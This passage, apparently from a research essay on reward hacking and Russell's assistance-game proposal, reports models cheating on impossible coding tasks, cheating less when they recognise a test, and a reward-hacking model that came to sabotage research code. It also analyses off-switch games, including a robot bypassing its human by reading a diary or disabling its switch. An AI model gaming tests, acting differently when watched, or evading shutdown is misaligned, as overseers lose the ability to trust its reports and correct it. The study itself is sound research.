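One reason may be that stronger models need to cheat less. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating*, found that attempts were concentrated on the hardest coding problems. If a test stays the same while models improve, its problems become easier for them and the temptation shrinks. *EvilGenie* (2025) gives this warning about its own finding that cheating by Anthropic's reasoning models declined over time. A test on impossible tasks avoids the difficulty, because no model can succeed honestly. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a summary for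 developers, gives the share of such coding tasks on which Claude models tried to cheat:

| Model | No special instruction | Told not to cheat | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% | 44% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% | 17% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | 72% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% | 31% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% | 47% |

Three successive versions of Opus cheated at the same rate when given no instruction. Some of the progress on ordinary tasks may therefore come from greater skill rather than greater honesty.

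Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results from a few days of work. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark still under development, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one scenario where Fable 5.2 cheated often, adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. If this holds up, low cheating rates in tests will become less and less reliable as evidence of how models behave in real use.

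These rates measure misbehaviour, while the first claim is about how much people benefit. A model that cheats on one task in a hundred and solves the rest may serve its users far better than an honest model that solves half. But users who can't tell a cheated result from a real one may rely on the cheated one. Neither the companies nor the outside testers have put a value on these outcomes, so the rates cannot show whether true utility has started to fall.

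### Would a cleverer machine know what people meant?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that stories of disastrous machines require a machine brilliant enough to transform the world but too foolish to understand an order. He argues that a really intelligent machine would understand what people meant. The usual reply is that a machine can understand what people want without pursuing it. For example, a machine that noticed plan C was bad for people would still choose it.

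During training, many language models reason about how a grader will judge their work, even when nobody has told them that a grader exists. Anthropic found such reasoning in most of Mythos 5.1's long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning. The company does not think this reasoning usually leads to cheating, but it does show that a model can distinguish what will score well from what the user asked for.

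Telling models not to cheat is a stronger test of whether they cheat because they misunderstand, since the instruction leaves little to misunderstand. In one group of runs, Kouremetis gave models a list of forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the instructions. Misunderstanding is not a plausible explanation for those cases.

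But the same experiments also partly support Pinker. Most cheating did stop when the instructions spelled out what was wanted, and newer models seem to respond better. On impossible coding tasks, the instruction lowered the cheating rate from 45% to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports a sharper contrast on impossible tasks on a computer desktop, where telling the models not to cheat raised Opus 4.6's rate from 24.0% to 31.6% but lowered Mythos Preview's from 13.3% to 3.8%.

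Developers train these models partly to do as people ask, so a better understanding of a request can lead to better behaviour. Pinker's objection has some force for machines trained this way, but not for a machine whose objective gives no weight to what people meant.

### Whether the objective improves as well

In practice, developers use stronger models to build better objectives, so the objective rarely stays fixed as capability grows. The clearest evidence that this helps comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that β fell smoothly as reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. With a larger reward model, the chatbot could therefore be optimised further before its gold score began to fall. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 it learned almost nothing.

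The effect of better optimisation depends on whether the grader improves along with the model, and Anthropic describes a case in which it did not. Some of the company's training tasks showed a model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded models that guessed common passwords or found a way round the screen. Anthropic later audited its computer-use tasks and found that about half rewarded hacks or were easy to hack. It had tested new tasks for such loopholes, but with older, less capable models that could not find some of them, so in effect the same objective became worse as the model improved.

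Anthropic removed the affected tasks from later training until it could improve them. It also found that weaker models could detect more of the loopholes when it gave them much more computing time and better prompts. So better graders can offset greater capability, but a company has to put in the extra computing time and work before the stronger model starts training, and it may not do so if it is in a hurry.

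### Bad habits and plain mistakes

A loophole in one training task matters more if its effects spread to other tasks. Anthropic built new tasks that gave models a login screen but no password, using software environments that had not rewarded guessing in training. Every Claude model it tested tried to guess the password every time, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious hacks in about 20% of runs. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the habit had spread. But all of its released models tried to guess, so the test cannot show whether the faulty tasks caused the habit or the models would have had it anyway.

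The survey by Wang and colleagues argues that a model can learn from small shortcuts to treat its evaluator as something to exploit. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, supports this. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. As expected, it learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage research code, although nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The wider misbehaviour therefore seems to have come less from the cheating itself than from the model treating the cheating as forbidden.

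All this suggests machines that pursue a wrong goal consistently, as the theory assumes. Many failures look more like ordinary error. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, from 2026, Alexander Hägele and colleagues separate the two with a standard decomposition:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when it repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. *Incoherence* here means the share of the error due to variance. Suppose two agents should each produce the number 0. One behaves as though it were aiming at a different number, averaging 3 with a standard deviation of 1, so its mean squared error is 9 + 1 = 10 and its incoherence is 10%. The other scatters around the correct number, averaging 0 with a standard deviation of 3, so its mean squared error is 9 and its incoherence is 100%.

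Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. These results weaken the case for treating every failure of a powerful model as the skilled pursuit of a bad goal. But unpredictable failures can also do great damage, and the remaining bias may be large even when variance accounts for a large share of the error.

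Even a consistent failure need not involve planning or cleverness. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy fell from 50%, no better than chance, to 7.2%. Nearly all of the fall came from missing answers. Because the reward favoured longer text, most responses came to hit the length limit, which cut off the last line, where the answer belonged. When the model did answer in the required form, in roughly 35 of 320 cases, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. By its users' standards the trained model was clearly worse than the original, so this is net harm from a fixed objective, though anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed it.

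### Recommendation algorithms

Russell's favourite example is the recommendation algorithm that maximises engagement, such as clicks, shares and viewing time. He argues that the algorithm can increase engagement by changing its users, since people with more extreme tastes may be easier to predict. Pan and colleagues mention earlier work reporting that too much emphasis on watch time harmed YouTube users' satisfaction.

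In 2023 Smitha Milli and colleagues audited the algorithm that Twitter used to rank posts. They asked several hundred users about the posts the algorithm chose for them and those they would have seen in a plain chronological feed. The algorithm showed more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said that its political posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected, so for politics, at least, the proxy it optimised did not match what people said they wanted.

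It is much less clear that this changes people. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, so the usual algorithms were evidently good at holding attention. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The change had no significant effect on how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics. Three months may be too short to undo years of exposure, and the users' friends were still on the algorithmic feeds.

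A later experiment did find an effect. For ten days during the 2024 election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). This changed users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. So the content of a feed can affect users' hostility, at least briefly, and the audit of Twitter suggests that ranking by engagement makes that content more hostile.

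None of these three studies varied the strength of the optimiser. Milli and Guess and their colleagues compared an engagement algorithm with a chronological feed, which is close to comparing an optimiser with none. Piccardi and colleagues changed what the feed favoured. Testing Russell's claim would mean giving similar users weaker and stronger algorithms, all trained to maximise engagement, and asking how satisfied they were and how they felt about one another. The platforms could run this experiment, since they routinely test new versions of their algorithms on some of their users.

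## Limits and corrections that let a fixed objective help

A platform that discovers its feed algorithm has optimised too far can do better without a perfect objective. It can forbid the algorithm to change certain things, reward it for different things, or make it optimise less. Each remedy depends on an assumption, and most give up some benefit.

### Freezing what the objective leaves out

In the recommender example, people ended up worse off because the machine reduced diversity and well-being to increase revenue and engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a machine that keeps every attribute omitted from the proxy at its starting level. If the proxy values the remaining attributes as people do, any rise in the proxy raises true utility by the same amount (their Proposition 2). For instance, with diversity (C) and well-being (D) both fixed at 7, true utility is A + B + 14, so a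 machine that raises A + B can only help.

In this example, however, it can't raise A + B, because the starting state, (1, 1, 7, 7), already uses the whole budget. The earlier gain from 16 to 20 came entirely from cutting C and D. People would do better with a proxy that includes one scarce attribute and one plentiful one. A machine that maximises A + C while B and D stay fixed moves to (5, 1, 5, 7), which is worth 18.

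It is also hard to freeze attributes that nobody has listed. One alternative is to penalise change in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein in which the machine receives a large penalty if the world is likely to end up very different from how it would have been without the machine. The penalty requires no list of attributes, but it also discourages the changes people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the idea to remain difficult to implement robustly.

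### Changing the objective as the work goes on

Designers usually revisit an objective after setting it. In a second version of the model, people check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the machine off.

This alone guarantees nothing. A wasteful enough machine could destroy a vast amount of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue before anyone checked on it, so the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately (Proposition 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is *efficient*, meaning that it cuts an omitted attribute only as far as it must to increase one in the proxy. People then build the proxy from the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, or utility per unit of budget. Near the current state, any efficient change that raises such a proxy also raises true utility, because it moves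 resources from attributes where they add less utility to attributes where they add more (Theorem 3).

"Near" matters here because the most important attributes change as the machine works. Proposition 4 guarantees steady improvement only if the machine moves slowly enough to stay within the safe neighbourhood until the next review. Suppose the recommender raises A and B by 1 each a day from (1, 1, 7, 7). People who review it every two days find it at (5, 5, 5, 5) on day 4 and stop it at the best possible state, worth 20. People who review it every three days see a state worth 19.7 on day 3, with A and B still the scarcest attributes, and let it continue. By day 6 it has reached (7, 7, 1, 1), worth 16, the same as at the start. A faster machine is safe only if people review it correspondingly more often, since one ten times as fast would reach (7, 7, 1, 1) in about 14 hours.

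The machine must also let people make the update. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this the key to the solution, but Thornley's theorems on shutdown give reasons to doubt that a capable machine would allow it.

Even if all these assumptions hold, updating can stall before it reaches the best state. Suppose the proxy can include only two attributes, and A, B and C are equally scarce, as in the state (4, 4, 4, 7.2). If people put A and B in the proxy, the machine may increase them by reducing C instead of D, so the guarantee no longer holds at this state, which has a value of 19.2.

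Combining updates with freezing removes this obstacle. At each review, people put the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the machine keeps all the others fixed. Proposition 5 shows that this converges to the best possible state if returns diminish in the usual way. The recommender example takes two rounds. Trading C for A gives (5, 1, 5, 7), and then trading D for B gives (5, 5, 5, 5).

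However, the second round needs a proxy that includes community well-being, which is hard to measure. Updating the proxy means people don't have to state all their preferences at once, but they still have to notice which neglected thing has become scarce and find a way to score it.

Chatbot developers already update their proxies. In *iterated* RLHF, they collect fresh judgements of the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model on those judgements, then train the chatbot again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds on a small chatbot, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never fully disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds. Training each new reward model on the judgements from all rounds so far, instead of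 only the latest, helped a great deal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that people can reverse any trade, so once somebody adds well-being to the proxy, a recommender that has gone too far can restore it. But in their experiment, Wolf and colleagues found that when each round built on the previous round's chatbot, the chatbot often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Going back to the original chatbot every time was more reliable, though it left less room for improvement. A company can't undo harm to a community this way, because it has no earlier copy to restore.

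### The right amount of optimisation

Marklund and colleagues showed that a perfect optimiser can be catastrophic when its proxy contains hardly any information about what people want. They say a weak optimiser of the same proxy can still be useful, even if nobody can freeze or update anything. They call this *Goldilocks' law*.

Their baseline is the contemporary value, which people get from a machine that knows nothing. The machine starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best to someone with no information, and shifts towards policies with higher proxy scores. It maximises

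λ × (expected proxy score) − (KL divergence from the starting choice),

where λ is the *optimisation pressure*. The theorem says that for any amount of information above zero, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a level of pressure at which people get more than the baseline. It requires only that some of the starting policies may in fact be better than others.

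For the proof, Marklund and colleagues build a proxy by adding random noise to a scaled-down copy of true utility. As the optimisation pressure λ rises from zero, true value at first rises at a rate of k × v, where k is the scaling factor and v is the average variance in true value among the starting policies. Both are positive, so a little optimisation pressure must increase true value.

Even the best level of optimisation pressure may help very little. Suppose there are 100 policies. Ninety lead to the same ordinary outcome, worth 1, and the other ten lead to ten different strange outcomes, each worth 0. Nobody knows in advance which policies are which, and a random choice is worth 0.9 on average. Let the proxy be 0.1 times true utility plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, drawn separately for each outcome. The best level of pressure is then about 0.06, which raises the average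 value from 0.9 to roughly 0.90025. Under unlimited pressure, the machine picks whichever of the eleven outcomes has the highest proxy score. That is the ordinary outcome about a tenth of the time, so the average value falls to about 0.1.

The errors in this example are independent of true utility, but that only keeps the machine from doing worse than the average *outcome*. A random policy does far better, because most policies lead to the ordinary outcome.

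Goldilocks' law establishes that a suitable proxy and a good level of optimisation pressure exist, but the designer's own proxy may not be suitable, and the law does not identify the good level.

### When to stop

To decide when to stop optimising a proxy, a designer needs some idea of how wrong it could be. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule based on such an estimate.

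An agent's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. Its expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in which behaviour can change, and the angle between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree. Training first moves behaviour in the proxy reward's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90°. Eventually training reaches a limit, because an agent can't take an action more than 100% of the time, and it has to change direction. Each change takes it further from the proxy's direction.

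If training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, and the true reward lies at most θ from the proxy, the true reward might be falling once φ + θ exceeds 90°. The rule is to stop training at that point, which a developer can detect because the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. This threshold is 17% of the steepest rate when θ is 10° and 71% when θ is 45°, so a designer who trusts the proxy less has to stop sooner.

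Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds such as grids and random networks of states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. But agents using the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of world. That is a large loss to accept to prevent a fall that happened in fewer than one in five experiments. It may be worth accepting where avoiding a fall is essential, and Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly for those cases.

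The guarantee also requires θ to be at least as large as the angle between the true reward and the proxy. If developers set θ too low, the result can be as bad as it would be without early stopping. They could estimate the angle by having experts judge some of the agent's behaviour, but this works only where experts can tell good behaviour from bad.

Chatbot developers more often rely on a KL penalty. In the version that Wolf and colleagues used, the chatbot's score for an answer is

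reward − β × log(P/Q),

where P and Q are the answer's probabilities under the new model and the original. They set β at 0.0001. An answer that has become a thousand times more likely then loses only 0.0007 points, a light penalty unless rewards differ by very little. Even a larger β would restrain the chatbot only on average, and a heavy-tailed reward can defeat that.

### Choosing at random from the top

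A cap on every individual action closes this gap. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a cap, which she called *quantilisation*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

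When q is 0.01, the quantiliser uses only the top 1% of the trusted distribution, so no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was in that distribution. Whatever hidden harms the actions have, the expected harm is therefore at most 100 times what it would be if the machine copied the trusted distribution. In general, the limit is 1/q times that amount.

In an invented example, ordinary actions have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100 and do no hidden harm. One disastrous action scores slightly above 100 and does people a million units of harm. A person would take it one time in a billion.

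| Fraction q | Average score | Chance of disaster | Expected cost | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 99.4 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.000001 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | −900 |
| Full optimisation | 100 | certain | 1 million | −999,900 |

A quantilizer set to 0.01 picks at random from the top 1% of a trusted distribution of actions, ranked by its objective. This can make the distribution's existing risks up to 100 times greater. If those risks are tiny, people get nearly all the benefit of full optimisation at almost no risk. They would get less benefit if the trusted distribution were itself dangerous, because a hundredfold increase in a serious risk is intolerable.

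Repeated decisions weaken the protection. If a disaster requires one particular sequence of ten actions, and the machine quantilises each action separately, the sequence can be up to 100¹⁰ times as likely. The limit of 100 still holds if each action contributes to the harm separately, but not if the harm comes from the combination. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

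Quantilising can also do worse than imitation when the score misses large benefits as well as large costs. Suppose 1% of a person's actions score highest and do 1,000 units of hidden harm, while another 1% score low and do 1,000 units of hidden good. If we imitate the person, the hidden harm and good cancel out on average, but a quantiliser with q at 0.01 takes only the harmful actions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that quantilising gives the best guarantee when there is a limit on how far the score can understate an action's true value. If there is no limit on how far the score can understate or overstate that value, only imitation has any guarantee.

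Carey also tried quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and a full optimiser learned to do this by falling over. Quantilisers beat full optimisers on all three tasks but clearly beat imitation only on the hopping robot, with q at 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task with a theoretical guarantee. The learned quantilisers only approximated the ideal one, which may explain the disappointing result.

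Randomising can also protect an agent from false readings of its reward. Suppose 100 situations really give a reward of at least 0.9, and ten others appear to give 1 but really give nothing. A maximiser settles in one of the ten and gets nothing. An agent that picks at random among all 110 gets at least about 0.82 on average, without knowing which readings are false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) concludes that such agents may give up a lot of observed reward yet often get more true reward. The guarantee can be much weaker when an agent can't stay in one good situation and has to spend most of its time moving between them.

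### The price of holding back

A limit reduces the benefit more when the best actions are rarer. In the table, one action in a hundred was nearly as good as the best, so a quantiliser lost almost nothing. Now suppose a machine looks for a new cancer treatment by quantilising over what human researchers would try, and they would find the right compound once in a trillion attempts. With q at 0.01, the machine finds it once in ten billion. The same cap makes both strange disasters and strange successes unlikely. Marklund and colleagues regard reducing risk without sacrificing capability as an important open problem.

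Competition makes limits harder to keep. In the table, a company that moves from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises its visible score from 99.5 to 100 and multiplies its hidden harm by 100. If customers see only the score, a rival that stays at 0.01 looks slightly worse. A company may lose customers if they notice the overshoot, as when a chatbot's answers get longer and less useful, but otherwise overshooting gives it an advantage.

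A company may remove its limits even if it suffers from the resulting harm. Suppose that doing so takes 5 in profit from its only rival and causes 8 in harm, which the two share equally. The company gains 5 and loses 4, so removing its limits leaves it 1 better off whatever the rival does. If both remove their limits, the profits cancel and each is 8 worse off than if both had kept them. If the harm falls on the public instead, the first company to remove its limits gains the full 5.

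Greater capability will probably strengthen this temptation, because a limit holds back a strong optimiser more than a weak one. A rule binding both companies would help, but someone would have to enforce it, and customers can't tell from a finished product what value of q or β its makers chose.

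## Why uncertainty about preferences gives a reason to defer

Caps, penalties and reviews restrain a machine that would score higher on its own objective without them, and Thornley's theorems suggest that a capable machine will often resist such restraints. Russell proposes instead a machine that expects to score higher if it lets people stop it. Such a machine must be uncertain about what people want and able to learn more about it from their behaviour.

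### Uncertainty that averages out

The flight-booking program showed that a machine that can never learn more about people acts as if it had a fixed objective. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves the same for a machine that takes a sequence of actions. The plan with the highest expected reward under an uncertain reward function is also the best plan under the average of the possible functions.

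This kind of uncertainty gives a machine no reason to accept shutdown. If carrying on is worth 10 on average and stopping is worth 0, the machine will carry on, whether the value of carrying on is certain to be 10 or could be anything from −40 to 60.

### A game with one payoff

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) defined assistance games, which they originally called *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in a paper of that name. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a person's goals by watching what she does. But a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should aim to get coffee for her, not for itself.

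An assistance game consists of:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a set of possible preferences, each represented by a value of a parameter θ
- a reward that depends on the state, the actions and θ, and is the same for both players
- a prior over θ and the starting state, which both players know
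- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count

Only the human sees θ. In the original game, θ never changes, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated version in which θ can change from round to round.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot makes office supplies for a woman who values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Without more information, it uses the average θ of 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50. But it could first watch her make two items. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if θ is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If she makes two staples, the average θ falls to 1/6, so the robot makes 90 staples, which have an expected value of 75. Averaged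 over her three possible choices, watching her first raises the expected value of the robot's work from 50 to 66.7.

The shared payoff also gives her a reason to teach the robot. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so without the robot she would make two staples. But a robot that expects people to do what is best for them at the time would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same advantage in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations that earned the most reward.

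### Three moves and an off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reduced the assistance game to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three moves:

- It can act at once, which gives her U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
- It can tell her its plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which gives her U, or switches it off, which gives her 0.

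Acting at once stands for anything that bypasses the human, including disabling the off switch.

If lightning rather than a person operated the switch, the robot would have no reason to wait. With a probability p of being able to go ahead, waiting would be worth p times the average of U, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A rational human is different because she stops the robot exactly when U is negative. Waiting therefore gives her U whenever U is positive and 0 whenever it is negative. Compared with the other two moves, it gains:

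waiting − acting = P(U < 0) × average loss when U is negative

waiting − switching off = P(U > 0) × average gain when U is positive

Neither amount can be negative, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, both amounts are above zero and waiting is better than both alternatives. "The Off-Switch Game" proves this as Theorem 1. The robot's incentive to defer is the smaller of the two amounts.

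The statistician I. J. Good, among others, proved a closely related result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know.

Russell illustrates the game with Rob, an AI assistant that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The philosopher Neth retells the example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) and adds a version in which Rob is more confident. In both versions, every value in Rob's range is equally likely.

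| | Rob is unsure (−40 to 60) | Rob is confident (−10 to 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Alice wants the hotel | 60% | 90% |
| Value of booking at once | 10 | 40 |
| Value of asking first | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 |
| Gain from asking | 8 | 0.5 |

Rob should ask in both cases, but the confident Rob gains only 0.5 by doing so. If answering the question causes Alice 1 unit of irritation, the confident Rob should book without asking.

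A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting. If the human is rational, waiting is only as good as the robot's best alternative, and if she might make a mistake, it is worse. But a robot can be certain about what the human likes without being certain of U. Rob might know Alice's tastes perfectly but not know that the hotel has flooded. If Alice knows about the flood, Rob still has a reason to ask her.

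### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the case for deference depends on how uncertain the machine is about what the human wants, compared with how unreliable the human is. Their example is an autonomous car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer her an off switch, because it can be nearly sure that she needs to arrive safely, and she is unlikely to understand the problem if something goes wrong with its driving.

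They measured this trade-off for a robot whose belief about U is normal, with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to defer is then

σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(correction).

*Responsiveness* is how quickly the human becomes more likely to let the robot go ahead as U rises, averaged over the robot's belief. A *correction* is a choice by the human that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on U. The second term is what it would expect to lose if corrections came at random.

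In the invented figures below, μ is 10 and the human judges U with a normally distributed error.

| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Spread of the human's error | First term | Second term | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 40 | 3.5 | 4.1 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.4 | 3.1 | −2.7 |

With σ at 20, the robot defers to someone whose errors are as large as its own uncertainty, but not to someone whose errors are twice as large. Like the toddler's car, the more confident robot in the last row acts without asking the human, though the less confident robot would consult the same person. If μ were −10, the incentives would be the same, but a robot with a negative incentive would switch itself off rather than act.

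### How uncertain to make a machine

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated the effect of making a robot more uncertain about what people want. The robot serves many customers, each of whom gives it a rough indication of what she wants. Its designer can make it more uncertain by programming it to treat these indications as less reliable than they are. This strengthened the robot's incentive to defer, but past a certain point it reduced the value that customers got. They got the most value when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified.

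The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. Being able to reject bad proposals doesn't help the human get a good one if the robot never makes it. If Rob ignored everything Alice had said about hotels, it would ask her permission every time but mostly suggest hotels she didn't want.

This complicates Russell's second claim, because an assistant can become more capable by learning more about the people it serves. As Rob learns Alice's tastes, it has less reason to ask her. If what it has learned is accurate, she loses little when it stops asking.

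### Beyond the bell curve

The formula for fallible humans requires a normal belief, which is often unrealistic. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) showed that for any belief and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five numbers. These are the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the chances that the human decides correctly in each case. With a slip in the printed formula corrected, acting beats waiting when

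P(good) × P(human errs, if good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(human is right, if bad) × average loss.

The left side is the benefit the robot expects to lose by asking, and the right side is the harm it expects to avoid.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that Wängberg and colleagues' model treats an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility. Although it sounds absurd, this assumption is harmless here, because with only two options, choosing wrongly means choosing the worse one. Their more serious objection is that the model simply gives the robot its belief, whereas in an assistance game the robot is supposed to learn what someone wants by observing her behaviour.

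In their own version, the human first sends a message consisting of choices between pairs of options. In their example, she compares risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her utility from these choices, then proposes a new recipe, makes it without asking, or does nothing. There are four cases:

| | Human is rational | Human makes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is certain of her utility | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
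| Robot is uncertain | Deferring is always best | It depends on the amounts |

If people make errors, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for deference. Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's utility, as a standard neural network would, never deferred. Three other robots that tracked their uncertainty, with varying precision, all deferred in some cases and made broadly similar decisions, so even a rough estimate of uncertainty was much better than none.

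They also showed that if each message reduces the human's payoff, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to someone perfectly rational. They advise people who want to keep control not to penalise a machine for asking. The human generally has no reason to lie in this game, since the robot is trying to maximise her payoff. But if she knew she was about to misjudge a particular option, she could gain by misleading the robot about it.

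Their follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), points to a problem with the usual way of collecting preferences. Developers ask people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and don't let them say that the two can't be compared. Someone forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A machine would treat the inconsistency as error, which weakens its reason to defer to that person. Letting people decline to choose would remove this source of apparent irrationality.

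The follow-up also shows that a machine can defer without being very helpful. Suppose a robot proposes whatever the human is most likely to accept. If it knows her utility and she is rational, she will accept any improvement on what she already has, however small. Benavoli and colleagues call this strategy "corporate" because it leads to many rounds of messages, which are profitable for companies that charge by use.

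### A robot that can find out another way

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source of information about U, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Suppose the unsure Rob could read Alice's diary and learn exactly how much she would value the hotel. Asking her is worth 18 if she always answers correctly and 15.4 if she answers wrongly 10% of the time. Reading the diary is worth 18 in both cases. The diary is therefore the better choice if there is any chance that Alice will answer wrongly, or if asking her has any drawback.

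Alice may be happy with the hotel Rob books, but she no longer chooses it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that a machine's deference depends on where it can get information, as well as on whether its uncertainty is well calibrated. A capable machine has less need to wait for people's decisions when it has more ways of learning about them.

### Premises that may fail

Neth argues that the case for deference depends on three strong assumptions: the robot maximises expected utility, is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and has perfect access to what people want.

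*The robot may not maximise expected utility.* Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and others allow vague probabilities. Designers might prefer such theories because many people are cautious about risk and ambiguity. But a robot that follows one of them may refuse free information, because it gives extra weight to the chance that the evidence will mislead it.

*It may not trust its own updating.* Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker is certain to apply Bayes' rule to what it learns. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so real machines can at best approximate it. A sophisticated machine would also realise that its hardware or software could fail. Neth argues that any chance of a faulty update makes it rational to refuse information in some situation. Suppose the confident Rob thinks there is a 5% chance that it will conclude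 the opposite of what Alice's answer indicates. Asking is then worth 38.5 and booking at once is worth 40, so Rob does better to book without asking.

The theorem holds in its original setting despite both objections. If Alice always knows what is best for her and Rob carries out her decision automatically, asking her is at least as good for her as either alternative, whatever U turns out to be. Rob therefore doesn't need expected utility or Bayes' rule to prefer asking. The objections matter when Rob has to interpret her answer and then choose for itself, or when her answer may be wrong.

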